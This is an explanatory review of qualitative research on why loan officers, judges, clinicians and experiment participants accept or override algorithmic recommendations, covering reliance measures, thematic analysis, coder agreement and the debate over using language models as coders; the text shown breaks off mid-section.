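# Why people accept or override algorithmic decisions: the reasons reported in qualitative studies

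## Accepting, overriding and reallocating an automated decision

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use automated systems to recommend or make decisions about people. Researchers often call all of these systems algorithms, whether they are short formulas that add up points or machine-learning models. People may accept the result, override it or pass the case to someone else, and they can usually give some explanation. Experiments have mostly counted these choices. Qualitative studies look for patterns in the explanations, which come from interviews, written answers, recorded meetings and the forms that staff fill in when they depart from a recommendation.

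### The possible responses

Suppose a shop owner applies to a small bank for $12,000 to replace a delivery van, and the bank's scoring system recommends rejection. The loan officer knows that the shop owner's income was low last year because of an illness that has since ended. She accepts the recommendation if she lets it stand for any reason. She may agree with it, click through out of habit, or think it is wrong but fear being questioned if the loan went bad. She overrides the recommendation if she grants the loan, replacing the system's decision with her own.

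She could also lend $5,000 now, or hold the file open until a new tax return arrives. This is partial acceptance, in which she follows some of the recommendation and changes or delays the rest. It deserves a separate name because being able to adjust a recommendation affects whether people use a system at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moved toward it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a standard measure called weight on advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. An officer who had $12,000 in mind, sees a suggested limit of $4,000 and settles on $10,000 has moved $2,000 out of a possible $8,000,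 a weight of 0.25.

Reallocating an automated decision can mean two things. A loan officer may hand the decision to another person or model, by sending the file to a senior underwriter or running it through a different system. Or she may change how a system has divided a resource. If it splits a monthly lending fund among applicants and gives a shop owner nothing, she could trim several other loans to make room for his. Only the second kind of reallocation settles the outcome, and it leaves other applicants with less. Applicants can sometimes choose who makes the decision too. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a car buyer whose bank offers a choice between an employee in the lending department and a computer algorithm.

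The responses available to a person depend on how the organisation has set up the system. Some systems only advise, and the officer must enter her own decision. In others the output stands unless someone changes it, so doing nothing counts as accepting, while overriding takes effort, perhaps a form and a supervisor's signature. An auditor can then learn little from a long run of accepted decisions about whether anyone looked at the files. A few systems allow no changes. If the bank's software sends the refusal letter by itself, the officer can't meaningfully accept or override the decision. The remaining options are an appeal, a move to another lender, or some way of making up the loss afterwards. People may also have authority at a higher level, over whether an organisation uses a system at all. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies,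 lists this arrangement as "human-in-command". According to the review, people's sense of fairness is likely to vary considerably with the kind of human involvement.

### Three positions

The officer, the shop owner and a stranger reading about the case would give different reasons, partly because they know different things. The officer is a worker who uses the system. She has seen hundreds of its outputs, knows the bank's rules and will answer for the result. The shop owner is the decision subject, the person the system makes a decision or recommendation about. He knows his own circumstances better than anyone but may not know what the system took into account, or even that there was a system. The stranger is an outsider whom a researcher asks to judge the case, usually from a one-paragraph description, and who neither gains nor loses by the answer.

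*The future of artificial intelligence at work*, a review of reactions to automated decisions in workplaces, calls decision subjects "second parties" and observers "third parties", and notes that research began with decision-makers and has only recently given the other two groups more attention. Participants in laboratory studies often only simulate these positions. A student who plays an admissions officer for an hour lacks a real officer's experience and accountability, and a survey respondent who imagines applying for a loan does not need the money. The reasons they give are evidence of how people think through a described case, but an actual loan officer might give different ones.

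### Why agreement does not prove influence

Concordance is a match between a person's decision and the system's recommendation, whether or not the system influenced the decision. For example, a loan officer may decide to refuse a loan before she opens the system, which then also recommends refusal. The bank's records would look the same if she had planned to approve the loan and changed her mind after seeing the recommendation.

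Agreement rates can overstate how much a system influences decisions. Suppose a system sorts loan applications into approve, reject or refer. Officers would choose the same option as the system in 33% of cases without seeing its output, and they choose it in 42% of cases when they see it. The output therefore raises agreement by a net nine percentage points, although a report of "42% agreement" suggests that officers followed the system in about four cases out of ten. If nobody moved away from the system's recommendation, those nine points came from the 67% of cases in which officers would otherwise have chosen something else, so about 13% of potential disagreements ended with the system's option. With only 100 cases in each group, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

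A trial of a risk-assessment tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows the same pattern with real decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed hearings at which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random subset of hearings, the judge received the output of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk of missed court dates and new crimes from age and criminal history, along with a recommendation based on those scores. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 hearings with the tool (75.5%). Without the tool, it matched the unseen recommendation in 659 of 943 hearings (69.9%). The tool raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Dyevre (2026), in *Man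 and Machine*, a review of the research on courts, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Randomly withholding the recommendation is one way to find out what people would have done without it. Another is to ask them first and show them the advice afterwards. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this comparison into their definition. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own:

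γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

Reliance is undefined when a person's first answer matches the AI's, so it is often lower than the agreement rate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting fake videos. People and AI disagreed at first in about 33% of cases. People then switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. A rough calculation from these figures puts final agreement at about three-quarters of all cases, though people switched to the AI's answer in only about one case in ten.

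An AI system can also influence people without changing their decisions. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, count a change in someone's confidence as influence, and argue that neither agreement nor the number of switched answers measures it adequately. In their four medical studies, with 330 clinicians, agreement with the AI reached 81%, while the highest value on their index of influence was 0.27. The two numbers are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but they show why a high agreement rate shouldn't be used as a measure of the AI's influence.

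### What experiments measured

The best-known finding in this field is algorithm aversion, the tendency of people in some experiments to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and chose whether their own forecasts of students' success or a statistical model's would determine a cash bonus. Some had first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how each student had really done. The model was the better forecaster but made visible mistakes, and participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. A later study in the series found the same result when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own work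 cannot be the whole explanation. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that writers also use the term "algorithm aversion" where nobody knows whether the human or the algorithm is more accurate, and even where people outperform the algorithm and are right to avoid it.

Other experiments found the opposite. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise their guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. The effect, which Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation, also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. It weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced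 forecasters in national security relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues also correct a common misreading of the 2015 experiments: participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a human.

In the usual definition, people over-rely when they accept a wrong recommendation and under-rely when they reject a right one. In the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, people accepted a fifth of the wrong advice that contradicted them and rejected about two-thirds of the right advice. Guo and colleagues object that nobody can know at the moment of choosing whether a recommendation is right. They say people over-rely only when they follow recommendations more often than an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would. They treat the inability to tell which recommendations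 to follow as a separate failing, because a person can follow the right number of recommendations and still pick the wrong ones. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes how high-quality AI may make workers less attentive by giving them an incentive to stop deliberating and follow whatever it recommends.

Later meta-analyses have examined when each tendency appears. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from consumer research and found a small average aversion (a standardised difference of −0.21) that varied with the subject and with how the experimenters labelled the AI. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a second meta-analysis reported by MIT Sloan (2025), attributes the difference to whether AI seems more capable than people at the task and whether the task seems to call for personal treatment. This is a plausible explanation of why people might trust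 an automated sales forecast but distrust an automated diagnosis. However, according to MIT Sloan's summary, coders rated the capability and the need for personal treatment in each study, so the more than 80,000 participants may not have been thinking in those terms when they made their choices.

### What a reason can add

The same acceptance rate can reflect different reasons. Two loan officers may each override a tenth of recommendations, one because the system lacks facts that she knows about applicants, the other because it predicts missed payments while he is trying to keep long-standing customers. More data might satisfy the first officer but not the second, who objects to the system's goal. People also accept recommendations for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites studies in which people took advice despite reservations about the system. *Algorithmic Assistance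 with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models one way this can happen. In the model, a judge or doctor faces consequences for departing from a recommendation, such as blame if things go wrong, and so follows it more often, even when private knowledge favors a different decision. The model is theoretical and does not establish how common such pressure is. It does mean that a bank could mistake a fall in its override rate for growing confidence in the system when staff are afraid to override it. A few honest conversations with staff might correct this error.

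The word "reason" has at least three meanings here, and a study can have good evidence for one and none for the others. A reason may be what caused a decision, what justifies it (whether or not anyone had it in mind), or what a person says or writes to explain it. The loan officer may write "income loss was temporary" on the override form. That is her reported reason, and if it is true, it may also justify the loan. But she could still have approved the loan because the shop owner reminded her of her brother.

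The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion provide evidence about causes, justifications and reported reasons. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the model's forecasts, so they could show that seeing them made people less likely to choose the model. Participants in the first study would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves, so the bonus did not justify preferring their own forecasts. In every study, the researchers also asked an open question, "Why did you choose" one set of estimates over the other. Participants answered it after making their choice and completing a further round of forecasts, when they already had a choice to defend. Reported reasons are the only one of the three that researchers can collect simply by asking, but even sincere ones can be wrong about causes.

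## How researchers turn explanations into themes

A bank that asks its loan officers why they accepted or overrode its scoring system's decisions may get hundreds of differently worded answers. To report the reasons, a researcher has to decide which answers express the same one. Most researchers start by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages of text. They then build themes, which are broader patterns of meaning, from the codes. Two careful researchers can do this differently and report different reasons from the same answers.

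Take six invented explanations, each from a different officer at one bank:

| Officer | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overrode a rejection | "Her income fell because she was ill. The system can't see that, and she's back at work now." |
| 2 | Accepted a rejection | "I'd already decided no from the bank statements. The score came out the same, so I was happy to sign." |
| 3 | Accepted a rejection | "I'd probably have lent to him. But if I go against the score and it turns bad, I'm the one explaining it." |
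| 4 | Overrode a rejection | "It only predicts missed payments. I'm trying to keep a family that has banked here for twenty years." |
| 5 | Accepted an approval | "It has seen thousands of loans like this one. I've seen maybe fifty." |
| 6 | Overrode an approval | "The numbers were fine, but when I met him he couldn't tell me what the money was for." |

### Reflexive thematic analysis, phase by phase

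The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published their guide to thematic analysis in 2006. It had more than 120,000 citations on Google Scholar by the time they wrote *Everything changes… well some things do*, which looks back on how their thinking had developed. They now call their method reflexive thematic analysis because it depends on researchers examining how their own training and assumptions shape how they read the data. *Thematic Analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2022) describes six phases, which researchers may revisit as their reading changes.

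The first phase is familiarisation. The analyst reads all the answers twice and notes anything that might bear on her question, such as officer 3 signing a rejection he disagreed with. She also notes how her own background might affect her reading. For example, she may expect people to talk about evidence because she used to study how doctors weigh test results.

In the coding phase she goes through the answers one at a time and labels every passage that seems relevant. She codes the first answer "missing context", because the officer knows a fact about the applicant that the system lacks. The second gets "confirmation", because the score matched what the officer already thought. The third gets "fear of blame", and the fourth "goal mismatch", because the system predicts missed payments while the officer wants to keep a customer. The fifth gets "the system has seen more". She first codes the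 sixth as "missing context" too, then changes it to "what a meeting shows", because the officer is relying on an impression that would have been hard to type into the system. In reflexive analysis, it is normal for codes to change as the analyst gets to know the text.

All of these codes stay close to what the officers said, and Braun and Clarke call such codes semantic. A latent code labels something the analyst thinks lies beneath the words. Officer 2 says he was happy to sign once the score agreed with him, so the analyst might add the latent code "the score as a second signature", although he never says he wanted to share the decision. Joy, Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, give real examples of both types from Joy's doctoral research on child protection in New Zealand, which drew on five policy documents and interviews with 24 social workers. Joy used the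 semantic code "Māori as hard to reach" for text that openly described Māori that way. Her latent code "brown-washing" marked what she interpreted as token uses of Māori words and concepts.

The analyst next generates initial themes by grouping codes that seem to share an idea. Braun and Clarke used to call this phase "searching for themes" but renamed it because readers took it to mean that themes already exist in the text. They think the researcher makes themes, more like a sculptor than an archaeologist. Here the analyst tries out two groups. "I know something the system doesn't" covers officers 1 and 6, and "I'll have to answer for this" covers officers 2 and 3. Officers 4 and 5 are left over.

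She then checks these candidate themes against the passages she has coded, and then against the whole set of answers. She notices that officer 5 used the same test as officers 1 and 6. He accepted the recommendation because he thought the system had better evidence, while they overrode it because they thought their own was better. The analyst redraws the first theme as "whoever has seen more should decide" and adds him to it. The theme now covers both accepting and overriding, a link she would have missed if she had started by sorting the answers by decision. Officer 4 still doesn't fit, because he objects to the question the system answers and doesn't claim to have better evidence. Since this is only one answer making a single point, she keeps "goal mismatch" as a code rather than a theme. In a larger dataset, she would look for similar answers.

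In the fifth phase she defines and names each theme. Her definition of the first might read, "Officers think that whoever has better evidence about the case, the officer or the system, should make the decision." This excludes worries about blame, which belong to the second theme. Joy and colleagues suggest asking at this point whether each theme has a central idea and whether its name conveys the analyst's interpretation. By that test, she could name the first theme "Whoever has seen more should decide" but not "knowledge."

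The last phase is writing up, though the analyst has been drafting since the start. She quotes the officers and explains what she takes the quotations to mean. Joy and colleagues say a common fault is stringing extracts together as though their meaning were obvious. They also ask researchers to explain specifically how they reached their themes, instead of giving a generic description of the six phases.

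Joy's own project shows that the process can be far from linear. She used the software package NVivo to code her material in increasing detail until the number of codes overwhelmed her. She quickly clustered them to restore order, but the software's hierarchy then kept her to those clusters. After a break, she recoded the data, replaced part of her theoretical framework and moved the work onto large sheets of paper. Some codes that had seemed relevant the first time no longer were. Her final analysis had one overarching theme and three themes within it.

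### Themes and topic summaries

In reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke reserve the word "theme" for a pattern of shared meaning around a central concept. They call a collection of different answers to the same question a topic summary. An analyst who grouped answers under "reasons for accepting" and "reasons for overriding" would be writing topic summaries. The second group might include people who mentioned an illness, a long-standing customer or an awkward meeting, and these answers share no central idea.

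Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, illustrate the difference between a topic summary and a theme with a student's online survey of people with pernicious anaemia, an autoimmune disease that limits the absorption of vitamin B12. Participants wrote answers to a few open questions. A topic summary would be "Experiences with GPs" (family doctors), perhaps divided into positive and negative experiences. One of the study's themes was "GP lottery", about how unpredictable a doctor's support was. It included people whose doctors currently supported them, because they worried that a change of doctor would end their treatment. A division into positive and negative experiences would have classed these people's experiences as positive and left out their worry.

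A topic summary's heading usually repeats the question, so a researcher can write it before reading any answers. That makes topic summaries convenient for a bank that only wants a list of complaints about its software. Braun and Clarke accept them in other forms of thematic analysis, but object when researchers claim to have done reflexive analysis and then present topic summaries as themes. They think this is probably the most common mistake researchers make when using their method.

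### A second analyst, different themes

A second analyst reads the same six answers. He once worked in a bank branch and remembers what happened to colleagues whose loans failed. All three officers who accepted the recommendation describe the score as a source of support. Officer 2 liked having it agree with him, officer 3 used it for protection, and officer 5 gave it more weight than his own experience. The analyst groups these answers under the theme "the score means I don't decide alone". The three who overrode the recommendation each refer to something outside the numbers: an illness, a family's history with the bank, or a conversation. He groups these under "lending to a person, not a file".

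Both analyses are defensible. The first analyst's themes connect officer 5 with officers 1 and 6, while the second analyst's themes include officer 4, whom the first left out. In their reports to the bank, she suggests giving officers a way to enter facts that the system lacks, and he suggests looking at who is held responsible for a failed loan, because some officers may be accepting recommendations they would rather override.

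Braun and Clarke argue that themes can be stronger or weaker, though not correct or incorrect, and that the data limit what an analyst can claim. The second analyst's reading of officer 5 is a weak point in his theme. "I've seen maybe fifty" may be a plain statement about evidence, as the first analyst took it, and nothing in the answer mentions responsibility. A supervisor could reasonably ask the second analyst for other answers that support his reading. If he had none, he should drop officer 5 from the theme or present the link as a guess.

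### The argument over coder agreement

In a reflexive analysis, one researcher commonly does all the coding, though many researchers would want to know whether a second person would code the same answers the same way. If an analyst produces meaning by engaging with a text, there is no correct coding for two people to converge on, and what she brings to the text is a resource. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke recall a journal reviewer who told them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias in a reflexive analysis, a request they think makes no sense for their method. A colleague may still point out things the analyst has overlooked, to enrich her reading rather than to check for agreement.

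This argument will persuade only people who already share that view of meaning, but a second objection should concern anyone who uses agreement as a test. Braun and Clarke say that high agreement requires broad codes, often about fairly superficial meaning. Two coders would easily agree on whether an officer "mentions the applicant's circumstances". They would agree less often on "the score as a second signature", though that code might be more useful to the bank. A team that drops every code with low agreement may therefore keep the reliable codes and lose the more informative ones.

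A reader who sees only one analyst's themes and a few selected quotations can't tell how many answers didn't fit those themes. Braun and Clarke rely on the analyst to be open about her position and process, which helps readers judge her interpretation but doesn't show them the answers she left out. Publishing all the answers, where confidentiality allows, would help more.

Other forms of thematic analysis use a codebook, a fixed list of codes with definitions and examples. The entry for missing context might read: "The officer mentions a fact about this applicant that the system did not have. Exclude general claims to know more than the system. Example: officer 1." Braun and Clarke use the term "coding reliability analysis" when several people apply the codebook independently and calculate how far they agree. They use "codebook analysis" when a team uses it to divide up a large dataset and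 keep track of the developing analysis, usually without judging quality by agreement. Applied researchers often choose codebook analysis because it suits deadlines, specific questions and teams that include beginners.

Published studies often mix these methods. Braun and Clarke describe one that claimed to follow their 2006 paper, although its two coders had identified themes first and then coded the data to test them, partly to count how often each occurred. They have found that studies commonly combine reflexive analysis with codebooks and agreement scores, and say authors seldom discuss the tension between them. A reader therefore learns more from what researchers did with the answers than from the method they cite.

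### Measuring agreement with kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa. Simple percentage agreement flatters coders, because two people who assigned labels at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the bank collects 100 explanations, and coders A and B each decide whether "missing context" applies to each one.

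| | B applies the code | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A applies the code | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A does not | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The coders agree on 30 + 55 = 85 answers, so observed agreement is 0.85. To find chance agreement, suppose each coder had applied the code at the same rate but without regard to the content of the answers. Both would apply it 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 of the time and both would leave it out 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.53. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.32 / 0.47, or about 0.68. This means the coders achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. In their encyclopedia entry, Braun and Clarke write that researchers typically take a score of 0.80 to demonstrate reliable coding, so by that convention these coders would need to tighten their definition.

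The score means that two people using the same codebook applied this label fairly consistently. Each of the other codes needs its own calculation. The score does not show that the label captures anything important, because coders trained on a poor definition can still agree perfectly. Even a kappa of 1 would not show whether missing context caused any officer to override the system.

Kappa also depends on how common a code is. If both coders had applied the label to 5 answers, only A to 10, only B to 5, and neither to 80, they would still agree on 85 out of 100. But chance agreement would rise to 0.78, and kappa would fall to about 0.32. Rare reasons can therefore get low kappa scores even when the coders disagree about only a few answers.

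The disagreements are often more useful than the score. Officer 6's answer could divide the coders, because "he couldn't tell me what the money was for" might count as a fact about the applicant or as an impression of him. Officer 4's could too, if nobody knows whether the system had access to the family's twenty years as customers. The team can settle such cases by discussion and rewrite the code's definition. Both coders applied the code to only 30 answers, but at least one applied it to 45, so the bank could report that missing context came up in anywhere from 30% to 45% of explanations, depending on how the team settles the disagreements.

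### What can be counted

Researchers who use a codebook apply the same definition of a theme to every answer, so a claim such as "about 40% of explanations mentioned missing context" has a clear meaning. The figure still describes reported reasons, and it applies to other officers only if the officers who answered resemble them.

Braun and Clarke are critical of reporting how often themes occur in fully qualitative research, and the loan example gives some reason for caution. The first analyst included officer 5 in a theme because of how she read two sentences. Reporting that the theme occurred in "50% of answers" would make her interpretation look like a measurement. She can still argue that officers apply the same test whether they accept or override. To find out how many of the bank's officers think this way, someone would have to ask all of them, or a representative sample, directly.

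Qualitative content analysis is closer to the codebook methods. Braun and Clarke's *Can I use TA?* quotes Hsieh and Shannon's 2005 description of it as sorting large amounts of text into "an efficient number of categories that represent similar meanings". A content analyst might sort 600 loan explanations into missing context, confirmation, goal mismatch, fear of blame and a few others. Good categories cover the material and can be applied by other people, which makes it easy to count the answers in each, though these counts have the same limits as any count of what people wrote. Braun and Clarke see little difference between this method and the more structured forms of thematic analysis. They still recommend thematic analysis because content analysts rarely state their theoretical assumptions, but they admit they are not neutral judges.

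Grounded theory aims to explain how something happens. The American sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed it in the 1960s, in research that included fieldwork on dying in six hospitals. In its full form, researchers analyse the data while they are still collecting it and use what they learn to choose whom to talk to next. They keep comparing new material with old and stop when they can fully explain their categories and the relations between them.

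After reading officer 3's answer, a grounded theorist might look for officers who had overridden the score on loans that later failed. If these officers described uncomfortable meetings with their managers, she would interview the managers. She might end with a theory of how new officers learn when it is safe to disagree with the system. She would judge the theory by whether it explained her cases, including officers who never learned to defer. Because she chose people for what they could add to the theory, she could not use the share who feared blame to estimate how common that fear was across the bank. Braun and Clarke note that many studies now use an abbreviated version of grounded theory, with smaller samples and all the data collected in advance, and that the result is often indistinguishable from thematic analysis.

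### Language models as coders

Large organisations may hold far more written explanations than any team can read, and researchers have begun to use large language models to code them. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter published in *Qualitative Inquiry* in December, opposes this practice in reflexive research. The letter, whose lead authors also include Clarke, was written on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They hold that methods such as reflexive thematic analysis need a researcher who is a subject with their own position and can reflect on it.

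Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter on her blog, lists its three objections to generative AI: it can't make meaning, qualitative research is work for humans, and the technology harms both the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. The signatories acknowledge that the third is more ethical than methodological. The first two depend on the account of meaning behind reflexive analysis, so they bear less directly on a team that wants a model to apply a fixed codebook. Such a team can compare the model's labels with those of human coders and calculate kappa, as it would for a new research assistant.

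In *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, one of the sharpest replies from outside the journal, Goh (2026) objects to the letter's position that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis". Goh has a commercial interest, as he runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research. He cites a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions in which an AI system reached 96% agreement with expert analysts when identifying pupils' reasoning. This doesn't answer the letter, because Braun and Clarke reject agreement as a test of reflexive work, whether the coders are human or AI. Goh also doesn't report how much agreement would be expected by chance.

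He has a better argument in a case where the system and the researchers disagreed. The researchers had dismissed a pupil's personal anecdote, but the system classified it as legitimate evidence, and they had to reconsider what they counted as reasoning. A human colleague could have prompted the same rethink, but might not have been available. According to the study, the analysis would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year without the system. Without a model, a hospital with thousands of override comments may realistically leave most of them unread.

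*Qualitative Inquiry* itself published several replies in 2026. In February, *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* argued against a categorical ban. In March, Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* endorsed the letter's core concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but denied that they justify rejecting every use. She proposed distinguishing analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Under this distinction, the first loan analyst could build her own themes and then ask a model to look for answers that contradict them, rather than ask it for themes. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) warned that outright rejection could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. In June, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer's *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*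 added that generative AI can't be judged as a single method because it is a varied group of models, many of them open and adjustable by researchers.

The evidence on how well the tools perform is more mixed than either camp suggests. Wheeler (2026), in *Technological reflexivity in practice*, used ChatGPT and two qualitative analysis packages with AI features on more than 5,000 short written responses, in which over 1,300 young people imagined the life of a fictional peer in 2050. Her review of earlier studies found that models could reproduce surface-level descriptive themes but had limited success with richer, interpretive codes. They also sometimes invented content or gave different codes when asked again. Those studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors. Better performance wouldn't settle the dispute, because the signatories object to a model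 doing the interpreting.

Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) built DeTAILS, a tool that divides the analysis of large collections of Reddit posts between a researcher and a language model. The researcher supplies her questions and background reading, and the model suggests relevant concepts. The model then codes a sample of posts and proposes a codebook, which she edits. It applies the edited codebook to the remaining posts and groups the codes into suggested themes. She can revise any of this at any point. Braun and Clarke's six phases inspired the design, but Sharma and colleagues stabilised the codes early because of the volume of text, and they acknowledge that the result is closer to codebook analysis.

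Eighteen qualitative researchers tested the tool, reported less work and found it useful. The model's output closely matched the researchers' final edited versions, but this doesn't show how much its suggestions influenced them. Novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much, and participants often spent their reflection on checking the model's work instead of questioning their own assumptions.

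## Written reasons collected in experiments

Loan officers' explanations are hard to compare because two officers rarely see the same file. In an experiment, a researcher can give hundreds of people the same recommendation, record whether each person uses it, and then ask for a written explanation. Most answers are only a sentence or two long, written by people recruited online and paid a few dollars, but they include reasons that can't be inferred from the choices alone.

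### A good tip that many people ignored

In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied written answers from a game in which each player runs a virtual kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to workers whose speeds they must learn by trial and error, and try to finish the burger orders in as few time steps as possible. Partway through, the chef, the fastest worker, leaves. For the last four rounds, players have only a sous-chef and a server, and before each round they see the tip "Server should cook twice."

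An algorithm derived the tip from the moves of earlier players. One player reported that the server took 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef took 8. At those speeds, they can cook all four burgers in 24 steps if they work side by side and cook two each. The sous-chef would need 32 steps to cook all four, and the best possible time for the whole order is 34. The tip still sounds wrong because the server is a slow cook.

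Sinchaisri and two co-authors had earlier run the experiment with 1,011 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who could earn bonuses for good results. Of those who received this tip, 19% reached the best possible time in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of those who received another tip or none. But only 24% to 48% of the people given this tip followed it. In another group, 83% to 88% followed a more intuitive tip from earlier players, that the server should cook once.

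Lee and Sinchaisri analysed the answers of the 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. They were asked what they had thought of the tip in the last four rounds and "how did you incorporate it in your strategy?" The second half is worded as if everyone had used the tip, so anyone who had ignored it had to contradict the question. The researchers coded what players wrote about engaging with the tip and grouped the codes into themes, but did not report how many answers belonged to each theme.

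Players interpreted the tip in four ways. A few took it as a rule, and one of them followed it in all four rounds and reached the best possible time in three. Others took it as a general direction. One wrote that she had used the server more for cooking but hadn't tracked exactly how many times, and the server did cook twice in two of her four rounds. This is partial acceptance, which would appear as inconsistency in a count of compliance. A third group saw the tip as an option to try, and kept or dropped it depending on the result.

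The remaining players ignored the tip at first, and some came back to it when their own plans stalled. One needed 38 steps in each of the first two rounds, then tried the tip and finished the next two in 34. Lee and Sinchaisri compare the tip to a focal point, an option that stands out among many, and argue that the tip can help even people who have rejected it.

Players also described six barriers to using the tip. Lee and Sinchaisri connect only two of them with trust: the tip seemed counterintuitive, and following it led to bad results. The other four concern how usable the tip was or how the game paid. A player who wrote that "somewhere along the way I got lost" may have believed the tip completely, and would probably have gained more from watching one well-played round than from an explanation of the algorithm.

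In a follow-up, 60 new players received the same tip and rated their agreement with statements about all six barriers.

| Barrier | What players described | Agreed in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintuitive | The server was the slower cook | 65% |
| Bad results | Rounds with the tip took longer | 57% |
| Hard to implement | The tip didn't fit into a wider plan | 47% |
| Unclear | Whether chopping counted as cooking | 25% |
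| Hard to track | Losing count of the server's turns | 38% |
| Worry about pay | Trying the tip might cost a bonus | 57% |

Players tended to report a weaker intention to follow the tip if they rated it as counterintuitive, hard to implement or responsible for bad results. The correlations between these three barriers and intention ranged from −0.26 to −0.46 in the last three rounds, but were weak in the first round with the tip. Players rated the barriers after the game, so they may have been explaining a decision they had already made. The ratings were also a poor guide to behaviour, since only bad results had a clear negative correlation with having the server cook twice, and only in one round (−0.27).

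Only one of the 247 players mentioned worry about pay in writing, but more than half of the follow-up players agreed with it when they saw it on a list. A list can remind people of reasons they wouldn't have thought to write down, but it can also encourage them to agree too easily. In the same survey, 62% said they had first seen the tip as a rule they had to follow and 70% as a hint they didn't have to follow, so at least 32% agreed with both. The real share of players who held back because of pay could be anywhere between the two results.

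Players who dropped the tip may not have lost much. According to Lee and Sinchaisri, players could finish in 35 steps with the server cooking once, just one more than the minimum. They suggest that the simpler tip could be worth more in the short run if players take too long to find the best use of the harder one. If so, a player with only four rounds could sensibly drop the harder tip because it went badly when they tried it.

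### When a suggestion seems to make no sense

In *Sensemaking and AI*, Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) studied how people respond when they can't see any logic in an AI's answer. In their first experiment, 193 employed graduates solved four number puzzles and explained their solutions in writing. The first three puzzles had simple rising patterns. The researchers then told half of the participants that their third answer was right and the other half that it was wrong, regardless of what they had answered.

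In the fourth puzzle, participants had to find the missing numbers in 4, 12, _, 28, _. Adding eight each time gives 20 and 36. About half of the participants could click to see an AI tool's suggestion, which was 40 and 36. The tool was described as 70% accurate in earlier tests. Its suggestion does fit a pattern, since 4 + 36 and 12 + 28 both equal 40, but nobody in the group without the AI gave this answer. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $1.32 on top of a base payment of $2.21. To discourage careless copying, the researchers said they would halve the bonus for a correct answer without an explanation.

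Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion, about 27 accepted it, and only three of them could explain it. Another 35 said they had spent a long time trying to understand it before rejecting it, and the rest said they had ignored it almost at once or from the start. Being told they were wrong on the third puzzle roughly tripled people's odds of accepting the suggestion, while being told they were right more than quintupled their odds of rejecting it without trying to understand it. These figures exclude 39 people who never clicked to see the suggestion, some of whom may have been the most determined to manage without help.

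The written explanations in this experiment showed only whether a person ended up with a reason for accepting the suggestion. In the second study, di Prisco and Dello Russo asked 50 management students to think aloud while solving the same puzzles, with a lottery for vouchers as the incentive, and interviewed them afterwards. This time everyone saw the AI's suggestion. Two coders independently classified each student's response, with a kappa of 0.94.

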